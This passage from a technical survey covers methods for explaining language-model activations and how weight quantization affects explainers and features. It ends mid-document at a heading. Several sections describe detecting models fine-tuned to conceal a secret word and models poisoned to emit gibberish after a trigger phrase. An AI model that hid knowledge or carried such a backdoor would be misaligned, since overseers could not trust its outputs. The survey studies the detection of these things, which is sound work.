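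Researchers can test whether an explainer is reading an activation or guessing by removing the activation. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* did this while keeping the trained explainer, which still improved on classification questions, where it could learn which answers are common. It did much worse on facts and gist, so the activation was evidently supplying information about the text.

Li and colleagues got a less reassuring result on a different task. They ran a subject model on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", swapped in an activation from a run about Rome, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. The explainer had to predict the outcome from the prompt, the location of the swap and the swapped-in vector.

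| Explainer | Subject: Qwen3-8B | Subject: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | 64.0% | 48.6% |
| The subject, without the vector | 59.9% | 45.2% |
| The other model, with the vector | 54.1% | 41.7% |

Removing the vector lowered scores by only three or four percentage points. An explainer could guess well without it because the prompt listed the possible answers and the location of the swap carried some information. The subject also did better without the vector than the other model did with it. Most of its advantage must therefore have come from something other than reading the vector, probably its tendency to give the same answers as the nearly identical model it was explaining.

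In another task, the explainer read no activations, only a multiple-choice question that included a hint, and predicted how the subject's answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself were correct 83% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B's predictions about Qwen were correct 58% of the time. A copy of the subject can in effect find the subject's answer by answering the question itself, which a small explainer built from a different model can't do.

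A stricter test is whether a model that reads activations can recover information that appears nowhere in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles, which answer arbitrary questions about a model's activations, on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification and predicting nearby text. They then tested an oracle on versions of Gemma 2 9B that Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

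In another test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. For the open models, accuracy on facts such as the person's favorite food was about 14%, up from 5% without training. The oracles can therefore recover information that isn't in the input text, but not reliably. The researchers note that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low.

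Explainers can give wrong answers that are specific and plausible. Zhao and colleagues gave several explainers activations from one-sentence medical summaries, using Llama-3.1-8B as both the explainer and the model being explained. When asked for the patient's name, the three explainers trained to answer questions invented one in 87% to 99% of cases and were right at most 9% of the time. For a summary about a 17-year-old with chest pain, all three described a sore throat and added warfarin, a blood thinner the summary didn't mention.

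The explainer that Zhao and colleagues trained to reconstruct text invented names in only 10% of cases. But preference training made it less accurate on other details. It gave the patient's sex correctly 96% of the time before that training and 70% afterward, the same rate as a model given no information about the patient. The rewards seldom depended on such details, so the training did little to preserve them.

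Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, check a description of an activation against the activation itself. One model describes the activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild it from the description alone. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained a version on Qwen3-8B in which the first model gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, which should discourage descriptions that ignore the activation.

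Rebuilding the activation accurately doesn't verify each claim in the description, however. A description with the right topic but the wrong name might allow a rebuild nearly as good as a correct one would. Both models also start by training on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), so they first learn to describe the input. The secret-word test gives some evidence that they pick up more than that. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, these autoencoders were applied to fine-tuned models that conceal a word, and they named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

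In all these secret-word tests, the explainer came from the same base model as its subject. Both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the subject, so the standard design can't use a small explainer for a large subject. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that an autoencoder can explain lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model without retraining, but moving to another model is a much bigger change. The small explainers have mainly been shown to recover text. Giving Qwen3-4B the activations of a 24B model with a secret word would test whether a small explainer can also uncover hidden knowledge in a larger model.

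Any such explainer would also need a way to flag its guesses. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate confidence on the secret-word task, using oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. When the oracle answered freely, the best-calibrated measure was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. If an auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked even better. Sampling twenty answers multiplies the compute needed for each question, which is more manageable with a small explainer than a large one.

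## What quantization does to an explainer

A team that lacks the memory for a large explainer can store each of the model's weights in fewer bits instead of switching to a model with fewer parameters. The rounding slightly changes nearly every weight, which could make the explanations worse.

### How quantization works

The simplest method replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a fixed step s:

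ŵ = s · round(w / s)

With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.23 rounds to 0.2. The file stores this weight as the whole number 2 and stores the step once for many weights. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7, so this step covers weights from −0.8 to 0.7, and rounding changes each by at most 0.05.

A single large weight can make all the others that share its step less precise. If one weight is 7, the step has to grow to 1 to cover it, and 0.23 becomes 0. Quantization software therefore gives each small group of weights its own step, which takes a little extra space.

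Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 70B model from 140 gigabytes to 35, so EleutherAI could run its quantized Llama-3 70B on one NVIDIA A6000, a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The 16-bit weights alone would have needed three of these cards.

Rounding errors do the most damage where a weight multiplies a large input. A method called AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the inputs that tend to be large. Before rounding, it multiplies the weights on those inputs by a constant and divides the inputs by the same constant so the products stay the same. With a constant of 2, the weight of 0.23 becomes 0.46, rounds to 0.5 and acts like 0.25. Its error falls from 0.03 to 0.02, and the largest possible error falls by half.

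GPTQ, another common method, rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the rounding errors. The 4-bit format in the bitsandbytes library is the most convenient of the three because it needs no sample text, but without that text there is less information about which errors matter.

### Explainers that already run at 4 bits

Quantized explainers have been standard in open research since 2024. Paulo and colleagues used a 4-bit Llama 70B as their main explainer and scorer. Puri and colleagues tested one quantized with AWQ, and it came close to GPT-4o mini in both roles. These results show that a 4-bit model can fill both roles, but neither study ran the same 70B model at 16 bits, so they don't measure how much quantization degrades its performance.

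This gap also affects comparisons between small and large explainers. Puri and colleagues label only the 70B model as quantized, and its descriptions scored 0.04 higher on clarity than the 8B model's. If quantization lowered the 70B model's score by 0.02, the benefit of its greater size would be 0.06. Quantization could therefore account for some of the apparent leveling off between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

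### What rounding costs on similar tasks

The closest controlled comparison is about self-explanations, in which a model explains its own answers. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters at full precision and at 8 and 4 bits. The models either explained an answer in words or edited a text as little as possible to change their answer to it. Quantization lowered the average quality of the explanations by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness, meaning how well they reflect what led to the answer, by up to 3.9%.

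One faithfulness test adds a bias to the prompt's worked examples and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Across 28 quantized models and three datasets, the share of faithful explanations fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Without one outlier, the average drop is about 1.6 points. The outlier, Qwen2.5-14B quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ, fell from 90% to 42% on one dataset, while the AWQ version of the same model scored 93%.

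Using more bits didn't reliably help either. An 8-bit version of Llama3-70B lost 9 to 11 points on each dataset, while its 4-bit AWQ version lost nothing. A team using a quantized explainer should therefore test the exact version it plans to run. Comparing it with the 16-bit original on a few hundred features would probably reveal a failure as large as the one in Qwen2.5-14B.

Language models used as judges may not detect the damage. Wang and colleagues had 48 people rate explanations for trustworthiness and coherence, and these ratings fell by up to 8.5% with quantization. The judge models' ratings correlated only weakly or even negatively with the human ones. A check on a quantized explainer should therefore use scores based on a feature's real activations, not another model's ratings of the explanation.

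When a model explains its own answers, quantizing it changes both the explainer and the model being explained. A feature explainer instead works on another model's activations and only has to find a pattern in the prompt.

In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) measured some of the other abilities an explainer needs. They tested five Llama and Qwen models on three tasks with very long inputs and two with short ones. The short-input tasks were writing factual biographies and writing stories that satisfy up to 39 constraints. Quantizing to 8 bits lowered scores by less than one percentage point on average. The table shows the average change in points at 4 bits.

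| 4-bit method | All five tasks | Biographies | Stories with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | −1.8 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| GPTQ | −2.7 | −1.9 | +0.8 |
| bitsandbytes | −6.9 | −2.1 | −1.0 |

The two short tasks are the better guide for an ordinary explainer, because Paulo and colleagues' explainer read only 1,280 tokens of examples per feature, while the long tasks use inputs of up to 128,000. The results on constraints suggest that 4-bit models can still follow instructions about the form of their answers.

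On the biography task, Llama-3.1-70B gave no checkable facts in 29% of its answers at 16 bits and in 52% with 4-bit bitsandbytes. If an explainer changed in the same way, it might more often report finding no concept, even for a feature with a clear pattern.

Quantization is much riskier with long inputs. On a test of finding facts in long texts, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points when quantized with bitsandbytes, while Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6. Losses also tended to be larger in languages other than English. An explainer that runs experiments over many turns builds up a long record of them, so quantization may degrade it more than it degrades an explainer that answers once.

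### Large and quantized, or small and full precision

The practical choice is often between two models that fit in the same memory. If N is the number of parameters and P the bits per parameter, the weights take up M = N × P bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) models the effective capacity of each parameter as a function f(P), which rises with the number of bits but levels off. The capacity of the whole model is then

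N · f(P) = M · f(P) / P

For a fixed amount of memory M, the best precision P is the one with the highest f(P)/P, where P is the number of bits per parameter and f(P) is the fraction of each parameter's contribution that survives rounding. For example, 35 gigabytes can hold 70 billion parameters at 4 bits or 17.5 billion at 16. The larger model has four times as many parameters, so it has more capacity unless rounding destroys at least three quarters of what each parameter contributes. Models typically lose only a few points at 4 bits, which suggests the damage is less severe than that.

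Results on reasoning tasks agree. In *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (about 2 gigabytes of weights) beat a 1.7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits (about 1.7 gigabytes), even though the smaller model could use 18,000 tokens to reason and the larger one only 10,000.

Wang and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for self-explanations. The table shows the percentage of faithful explanations on three datasets, with memory calculated from the number of parameters. The 4-bit models use AWQ.

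| Model | Weights | eSNLI | HealthFC | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16-bit | 14 GB | 90.2 | 93.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 4-bit | 16 GB | 92.6 | 96.3 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 16-bit | 28 GB | 90.0 | 94.3 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 4-bit | 36 GB | 95.6 | 96.9 | 90.8 |

The larger quantized model is more faithful in every comparison, by 2 to 6 points, though the 72B model uses somewhat more memory than the 14B one.

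Explanation quality shows no such advantage. The 4-bit 32B model scored worse than the 7B model on both similarity to human explanations and number of errors. But the 32B model also scored worse at full precision, so quantization can't be the main reason. Some larger models are simply worse at a given task than smaller ones.

Four bits per weight seems close to the limit for models quantized after training. *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) cites Apple's on-device model, which needs an average of 3.7 bits per weight to match the uncompressed version and shows no significant loss at 3.5. Models trained at low precision can use fewer bits. In the same paper, a model with 131 million parameters at an average of 1.82 bits took up 29 megabytes and beat one with 55 million parameters. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that the best precision for a fixed amount of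 memory falls as the training budget grows. These results are for general language modeling, so they are only indirect evidence about explainers at 2 or 3 bits.

Models that take up the same amount of memory can also run at different speeds. A 70B model at 4 bits still does roughly nine times as much arithmetic per token as an 8B model. Quantization mainly speeds up generating output, when the hardware spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. But an explainer processes far more text than it generates, with about 960 input tokens and 30 output tokens per feature in EleutherAI's tests. A large quantized model is probably the better choice for explaining a few thousand important features, but for millions of features, the small model's speed may matter more than the large one's extra quality.

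### Reading raw weights on a laptop

In November 2026, the programmer Simon Willison asked a quantized model to work out what a network does from its weights alone. The experiment came from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), in which Takehi, Teoh and colleagues trained four small networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a grid. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of each network as plain text and asked which game the network played. Astra named all four games correctly, though it couldn't run any code.

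Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave the same prompts to an open 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. His quantized version took up 17 gigabytes instead of the 54 it would need at 16 bits. That is about 5 bits per parameter, because the nominally 4-bit format stores some weights more precisely. By the time he published, the model had finished three of the games and identified all three.

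| Game | Time | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 46 min 12 s | 72% |
| Breakout | 52 min 25 s | 88% |
| Pong | 1 h 4 min 54 s | 75% |

The model generated 43,506 tokens of reasoning before it answered "Pac-Man". Quantization let the model fit on the laptop but did not shorten this reasoning. Willison found in an earlier post, *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (2026), that a simple drawing took 21 minutes at the default reasoning setting and just over two minutes with reasoning turned off.

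Three correct answers are not much evidence, and Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, makes the same criticism of the original study, where some results rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B 33 times on each of the four networks. The model was right in 50 of 132 runs (38%), compared with 17 of 116 (15%) when they shuffled the weights. Astra was right in all 12 of its runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right in all 12 of its own.

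The chance of getting all three of Willison's games right in one attempt each is about 5% at the success rates Goworek and colleagues measured. Willison may have been lucky, or his setup may have worked better. Goworek and colleagues don't report the precision of their Qwen model, so we can't tell from the difference in results whether quantization helped or hurt. But if 38% is closer to the model's usual accuracy, its stated confidence was far too high.

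The task is also easier than it sounds. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the prompt labels the network's inputs. Each input stands for one type of object, such as the player or an obstacle, in one cell of the grid. It connects to 32 units in the first layer, and these connections make up 16,000 of the 17,253 weights. For object type c in cell (i, j), the overall strength of the connections is

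H(i, j, c) = √(Σₖ W(i, j, c, k)²)

where k runs over the 32 units. Plotting H as a heatmap takes three lines of code and reveals much of the game. The player's map for Breakout has a horizontal line along the bottom, where the paddle moves, and the map for Pac-Man shows the maze.

To test how much a model can recover beyond this layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games. Astra recovered where things were but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a mole in Whac-A-Mole. Qwen did much worse, finding the three-by-three arrangement of mole holes in 3 of 10 runs and never describing a game accurately.

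Even a frontier model may fill in from memory what it can't work out from the weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset of animals and vehicles, but Ahmed had changed the order of its outputs. Claude correctly worked out which outputs belonged together, but it named them in the standard order, so every name was wrong. It also mistook three networks trained on pictures of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks.

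The networks in these tests were far smaller than the models reading them. Qwen3.8-27B has about 1.6 million times as many parameters as each of the game networks. Honnibal (2026) notes in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the only networks the original study examined using raw weights alone had 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, Astra could also run Python code.

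Goworek and colleagues did try language models without code, though still small ones. They trained pairs of models with 190 million parameters, and one model in each pair learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Qwen picked out the poisoned model in 23 of 28 completed runs when the harmful examples were mixed in throughout training, but in 8 of 21, no better than guessing, when they came only at the end. Neither Qwen nor Astra ever found the trigger or described what the poisoned model would do.

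## Whether a quantized copy can stand in for the original model

Quantizing the subject model, unlike quantizing the explainer, changes the activations being explained. A researcher may study a quantized copy because the original is too large to run. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 203 at 4 bits. The researcher's findings about the copy have to be true of the original too. A company may instead explain the features of the original and then deploy a quantized copy, in which case the explanations have to be true of the copy.

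How closely the quantized copy must match the original depends on the use. A label such as "legal terms" still applies if the feature responds mainly to the same kind of text. For an alarm that goes off when the feature fires, the feature must fire on the same tokens and about as strongly. Changing the model's behavior by amplifying or removing the feature also requires it to have the same effect on the output.

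### Feature damage under a fixed autoencoder

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) compares the features of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, with those of their quantized copies, token by token. For each model, Duan used an existing autoencoder trained on the full-precision version to extract features from both the original and the copies. Training a new autoencoder on each copy would have confounded the comparison, because autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different features.

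The copies had their weights rounded to between 8 and 4 bits, with one step for all the weights that feed a given output of a layer. At b bits, that step is

s = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

Duan ran about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through the Pythia models and 500,000 through the Gemma models. A feature's stability score is the Pearson correlation between its activations in the original and in the copy. This is the same formula as the simulation score, with the copy's activations in place of the simulator's predictions. A feature counts as survived if its score is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5.

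Duan compared this with the usual test of a quantized model, perplexity. If pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pₜ)

A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

| Bits | Pythia: perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Gemma: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged |
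|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | 0% | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | 1.0% | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | 12.6% | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +371% | 14.5% | 37.7% | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of its features degraded. Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so a change that matters on only a few of them barely affects it. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports a similar problem with factual knowledge. At the best settings, rounding activations to 4 bits raised perplexity by 6% to 16% and lowered accuracy on factual questions by 10% to 23%. The lost facts were mostly rare.

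Gemma's apparent improvement is weak evidence because the model predicted text badly even at full precision. Its perplexity was 459 when Duan split the text into blocks of 256 tokens. With a sliding window of 2,048 tokens it was still 46, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 7.9 for Qwen3-4B on text from the same collection. One possible cause is a missing start-of-text marker, which Sathyanarayanan and Xu add to every window for Gemma. Gemma was probably not working normally, so its lower perplexity after rounding is weak evidence of how rounding would affect a model that was. The same problem could have affected Gemma's feature scores. Pythia gives more reliable evidence for the weaker claim that features can degrade with little change in perplexity. At 7 bits, its perplexity rose by only 2.3%, but 13.7% of its features degraded.

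The survival rates also depend heavily on the cutoff. Pythia's rate at 6 bits was 62.4%, but it would be 80% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with one of 0.95. Gemma's median correlation at 6 bits was 0.903, so about half its features fell below the cutoff, many narrowly.

For an explanation, a correlation of 0.9 is a small loss. If an explanation has a simulation score of r on the original, and the copy's activations correlate with the original's at c, then

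score on the copy = r × c

provided that the changes in activation are unrelated to the simulator's predictions. An explanation that scores 0.60 would score 0.54 at a correlation of 0.9. At 4 bits, Gemma's mean correlation was 0.49, which would bring the score down to about 0.30.

### Which features suffer

Features that never activate strongly are the least likely to survive quantization. Duan divided the features into quarters by their peak activation in the original model. At 6 bits, 13% of Pythia's features survived in the lowest quarter and 96% in the highest. For Gemma, the figures were 5% and 92%. A simple statistical model predicted survival with an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma, using only four measurements from the original (how often a feature activates, its mean activation, its peak activation and the ratio of peak to mean). A user can therefore identify the features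 likely to be lost before quantizing the model.

Duan only tested features that fire on more than one token in a thousand, which left out 83% of Pythia's features and 56% of Gemma's, including all of the rarest. Among the features tested, frequent ones did worse than rare ones. This gives little reassurance about the most worrying features, which may fire too rarely to have been included.

Depth can make a large difference. The table's Pythia results come from layer 4. At layer 2, 99.95% of features survived at 6 bits and 94.7% at 5 bits. Rounding errors have fewer layers to build up in by layer 2, but the two layers also have different autoencoders.

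The 4-bit row is probably too pessimistic for the models people deploy. Duan simulated plain rounding and did not test methods such as GPTQ or AWQ, which try to limit the effects of rounding. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, quantizing the larger Pythia-1.4B to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ raised perplexity from 19.7 to 20.1 and 20.5, or by 2% and 4%. Duan's 7-bit rounding raised Pythia-70M's perplexity by a similar percentage. If feature damage tracked perplexity in the same way, around 15% of features would degrade instead of 85%. This is only a guess, and it relies on perplexity, which Duan's results call into question as a measure.

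### A feature near its threshold

Why weak features suffer is easiest to see in the autoencoder Duan used for Gemma. It comes from a collection called Gemma Scope, whose autoencoders use a function called JumpReLU in place of ReLU, according to Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. Each feature has a threshold θ. If a is the feature's value before the function is applied, its activation is

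f = a if a > θ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a layer computes a = 0.64z₁ + 0.33z₂ from two inputs, and a feature fires with activation a when a exceeds a threshold of 1.25. On a token with inputs (1, 2), a is 1.30 and the feature fires. Rounding the weights to the nearest 0.1 makes them 0.6 and 0.3, which lowers a to 1.20. The feature's activation falls from 1.30 to 0, although a has changed by only 8%. On a token with inputs (3, 4), the same rounding lowers a from 3.24 to 3.00, and the feature still fires.

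Suppose the feature fires on four tokens out of ten, with activations of 1.28, 1.30, 1.40 and 1.50. If rounding lowers each by 8%, the first two fall below the threshold and become 0, while the others become 1.29 and 1.38. The correlation between the original and new activations is 0.67, so the feature counts as degraded under the stability score. If the original activations had been twice as large, all four would have stayed above the threshold and the correlation would be 1.

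In a real model, rounding some weights up and others down can also push a feature over its threshold on tokens where it was inactive. Rounding the activations as well as the weights makes features more likely to switch off, because values smaller than half a rounding step become zero. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded activations to 4 bits at one layer, the total activation of the autoencoder features fell by about 2.3%, whereas random noise of the same size raised it by 2.2%.

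Quantization should affect a feature's label less than it affects an alarm based on that feature. An explainer writes the label mostly from the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and these are the least likely to fall below the threshold after quantization. It could therefore write much the same label from either version, even if the alarm missed many weaker cases.

### Neuron counts

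In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They used bitsandbytes to quantize six models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters to 8 and 4 bits, and examined MLP neurons in the first, middle and last layers. They call a neuron dead if its activation stays between −0.1 and 0.1 across a whole dataset. In OPT-6.7B, the only one of the six that uses ReLU, the activation must stay at exactly 0.

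The number of dead neurons hardly changed after quantization. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. For Phi-2, the figures were 21.51% and 21.46%. The other four models had almost no dead neurons at any precision. The largest relative change was in the middle layer of OPT-6.7B, from 0.24% to 0.35%.

Singh and Sajjad also counted the neurons that contribute most to the model's answers on a set of yes-or-no questions. They measured each neuron's contribution with integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes the input from a neutral baseline to the real text and adds up the neuron's effect on the answer along the way. They called a neuron salient if its contribution was more than 0.8 times the largest in its layer.

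| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

Quantization increased the number of salient neurons in the two smallest models and reduced it in two of the three larger ones. Singh and Sajjad suggest that rounding noise makes a small model rely on more neurons, while in a large model it suppresses some of the many neurons across which computation is spread. The trend is weak evidence for this because it rests on five models, one of which is an exception, and because 8-bit rounding added more salient neurons to both small models than the coarser 4-bit rounding did. Nearly all of Mistral's drop comes from its first layer, where the count fell from 513 to 142.

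These results don't contradict Duan's, because the number of dead neurons can stay the same while the other neurons behave differently. A neuron that fires on "plaintiff" in the original and on "Tuesday" in the copy is alive in both, but its activations in the two models are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Keeping a neuron near zero across thousands of texts takes a drastic change, while a much smaller one can alter where it fires. The quantization methods also differ. At 4 bits, bitsandbytes changes the weights less than Duan's rounding does because it uses a separate step size for each small block of weights.

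Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, checked whether the same neurons fire on the same prompts. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ and tested its recall of simple facts. At 4 bits, the most active 1% of neurons largely matched those of the original. The MLP outputs had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original's (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles), even on facts the copy got wrong. At 2 bits, only about a tenth of the neurons in either model's top 1% were in both, and the MLP outputs were unrelated to the original's.

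### Circuits, directions and probes

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the copy still computes its answers the same way as the original. They replaced an activation in the copy with the original's activation at the same place and checked whether the correct answer became more likely. In the 4-bit model, this worked at the last token of the fact's subject, in the early layers. Setting activations to zero there did the most harm in both the original and the 4-bit copy. Tracing how a 4-bit copy recalls a fact therefore probably reveals something true of the original. Replacing activations at the subject didn't make the correct answer more likely in the 2-bit model, so that model is a poor substitute.

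Directions computed from many examples also change little under quantization. A common method subtracts the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. Averaging cancels much of the rounding error on individual tokens, and the method involves no threshold. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) computed the direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. In two Llama models, the direction from the 8-bit and AWQ copies had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original's. For pruned copies, which have some weights set to zero, the similarity was between 0.34 and 0.90.

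In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) compared the directions that control sentiment or the length of the model's reasoning in original models and their 4-bit copies, and found similarities of 0.945 to 0.990. They recomputed the directions in each copy, so they did not test whether the original's directions would work in the copies. Quantization can also reduce a model's other abilities even when these directions remain similar. The 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B solved 36.5% of a set of math problems, compared with 54.5% for the original.

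Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, transferred steering vectors from full-precision models to their 4-bit copies. These vectors are added to a model's activations as it writes, in this case to make Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3.1 2B less toxic. Vectors computed at full precision worked about as well in the 4-bit copies as vectors recomputed there. For the simplest method and the most effective one, the transfer caused no statistically significant increase in toxicity, and the confidence intervals ruled out an increase of more than 14% of the toxicity remaining under the simplest method.

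Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, also seem to keep working after quantization, though the evidence is less direct. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect unsafe requests in four base models and applied them to fine-tuned successors. The relevant direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the same set of prompts changed by less than 0.03. A similarity of 0.945 corresponds to a rotation of 19 degrees, so 4-bit rounding may degrade a probe no more than fine-tuning does.

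In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) moved probes between 32-bit and 16-bit versions of three models and between batch sizes, but did not test low-bit weights. Only 0.076% of probe verdicts changed when both versions processed the same prompt. When the versions generated their own continuations and the texts diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed. Average accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because errors in one direction canceled errors in the other.

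Most work on transferring autoencoders concerns pruning, but it is still relevant because Duan found that pruning and rounding damage largely the same features. When the two had a similar effect on perplexity, the rank correlation between their damage to each feature was 0.98. Gupte and colleagues pruned half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and the original autoencoders worked nearly as well on the pruned models as newly trained ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (*How Pruning Reshapes Features*, 2026) measured the share of variation in the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. For Gemma 3 1B, this share rose from 1.1% to 2.4% when they removed half the weights with a careful method, and to 7.7% when they simply removed the smallest ones.

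Low reconstruction error shows that an autoencoder can still describe the copy's activations, but not that each feature fires on the same inputs as before. In Duan's test, removing the smallest 16% of Gemma 2 2B's weights pushed 61% of the features below the survival cutoff. Strong activations dominate average reconstruction error, so it can stay low even when weak features are damaged, as can perplexity.

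### Checks before carrying explanations over

Testing whether explanations from one version hold for the other takes modest resources, since Duan's comparison needed at most 500,000 tokens per model.

1. Run both versions on the same fixed text with the same autoencoder, using the exact quantized file that will be deployed or studied. If each version writes its own text, differences in wording will mix with differences in the features.
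2. Compare the original with itself first. The correlations should be 1, as they were for Duan, and anything lower points to a fault in the setup.
3. Compute the correlation for each feature that matters, along with the share of its original firings that the copy misses and the number of new ones. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens fires only about five times in 500,000, so rare features need texts chosen to activate them.
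4. Score the explanation again on the other version's activations, using the same scorer and texts. A feature can change in ways the explanation never captured, and then the score will hardly move.
5. Reset any alarm threshold using the copy's own activations.
6. If the explanation will guide an intervention, amplify or remove the feature in both versions and compare the outputs. Duan did not test whether features keep their effects, so a high correlation is not enough here.

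Perplexity and overall similarity scores can't replace the third check. In one of Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, rounding raised perplexity by a factor of more than seven million, but a standard measure of similarity between the original and quantized models' activations was 0.916 out of 1.

A researcher who can't run the original even briefly can compare the 4-bit copy with an 8-bit copy instead, and distrust the features that differ. The 8-bit copy needs half the original's memory, and 98% to 99% of the features Duan tested survived at that precision.

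## What happens when the explained model is larger

A team with reliable activations from a very large model still needs an explainer, and researchers have rarely tested explainers much smaller than the model they explain. The table lists the size ratio (the explained model's parameter count divided by the explainer's) in the main experiments.

| Explainer | Subject | Works from | Size ratio | Study |
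|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-2 XL | Example texts | under 0.001 | Bills and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Example texts | 0.13 | Paulo and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B | Example texts | 1 | Choi and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Example texts | 1.1 | Paulo and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B (probably) | Example texts | about 2 | Puri and colleagues |
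| Qwen3-4B | Yi-1.5-34B | Activations | 8.5 | *Universal Activation Verbalizer* |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mistral Small 24B | Activations | 40 | Zhao and colleagues |

In these studies, explainers that work from example texts explained models at most about twice their size. Llama 3.2 1B, the explainer at that ratio, often failed to follow the output format, so its low scores are weak evidence about the effect of the size difference. The higher ratios come from explainers that read activations, and those tests mostly measured how well the explainer could recover the explained model's input text.

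### Why scores fell for larger subjects

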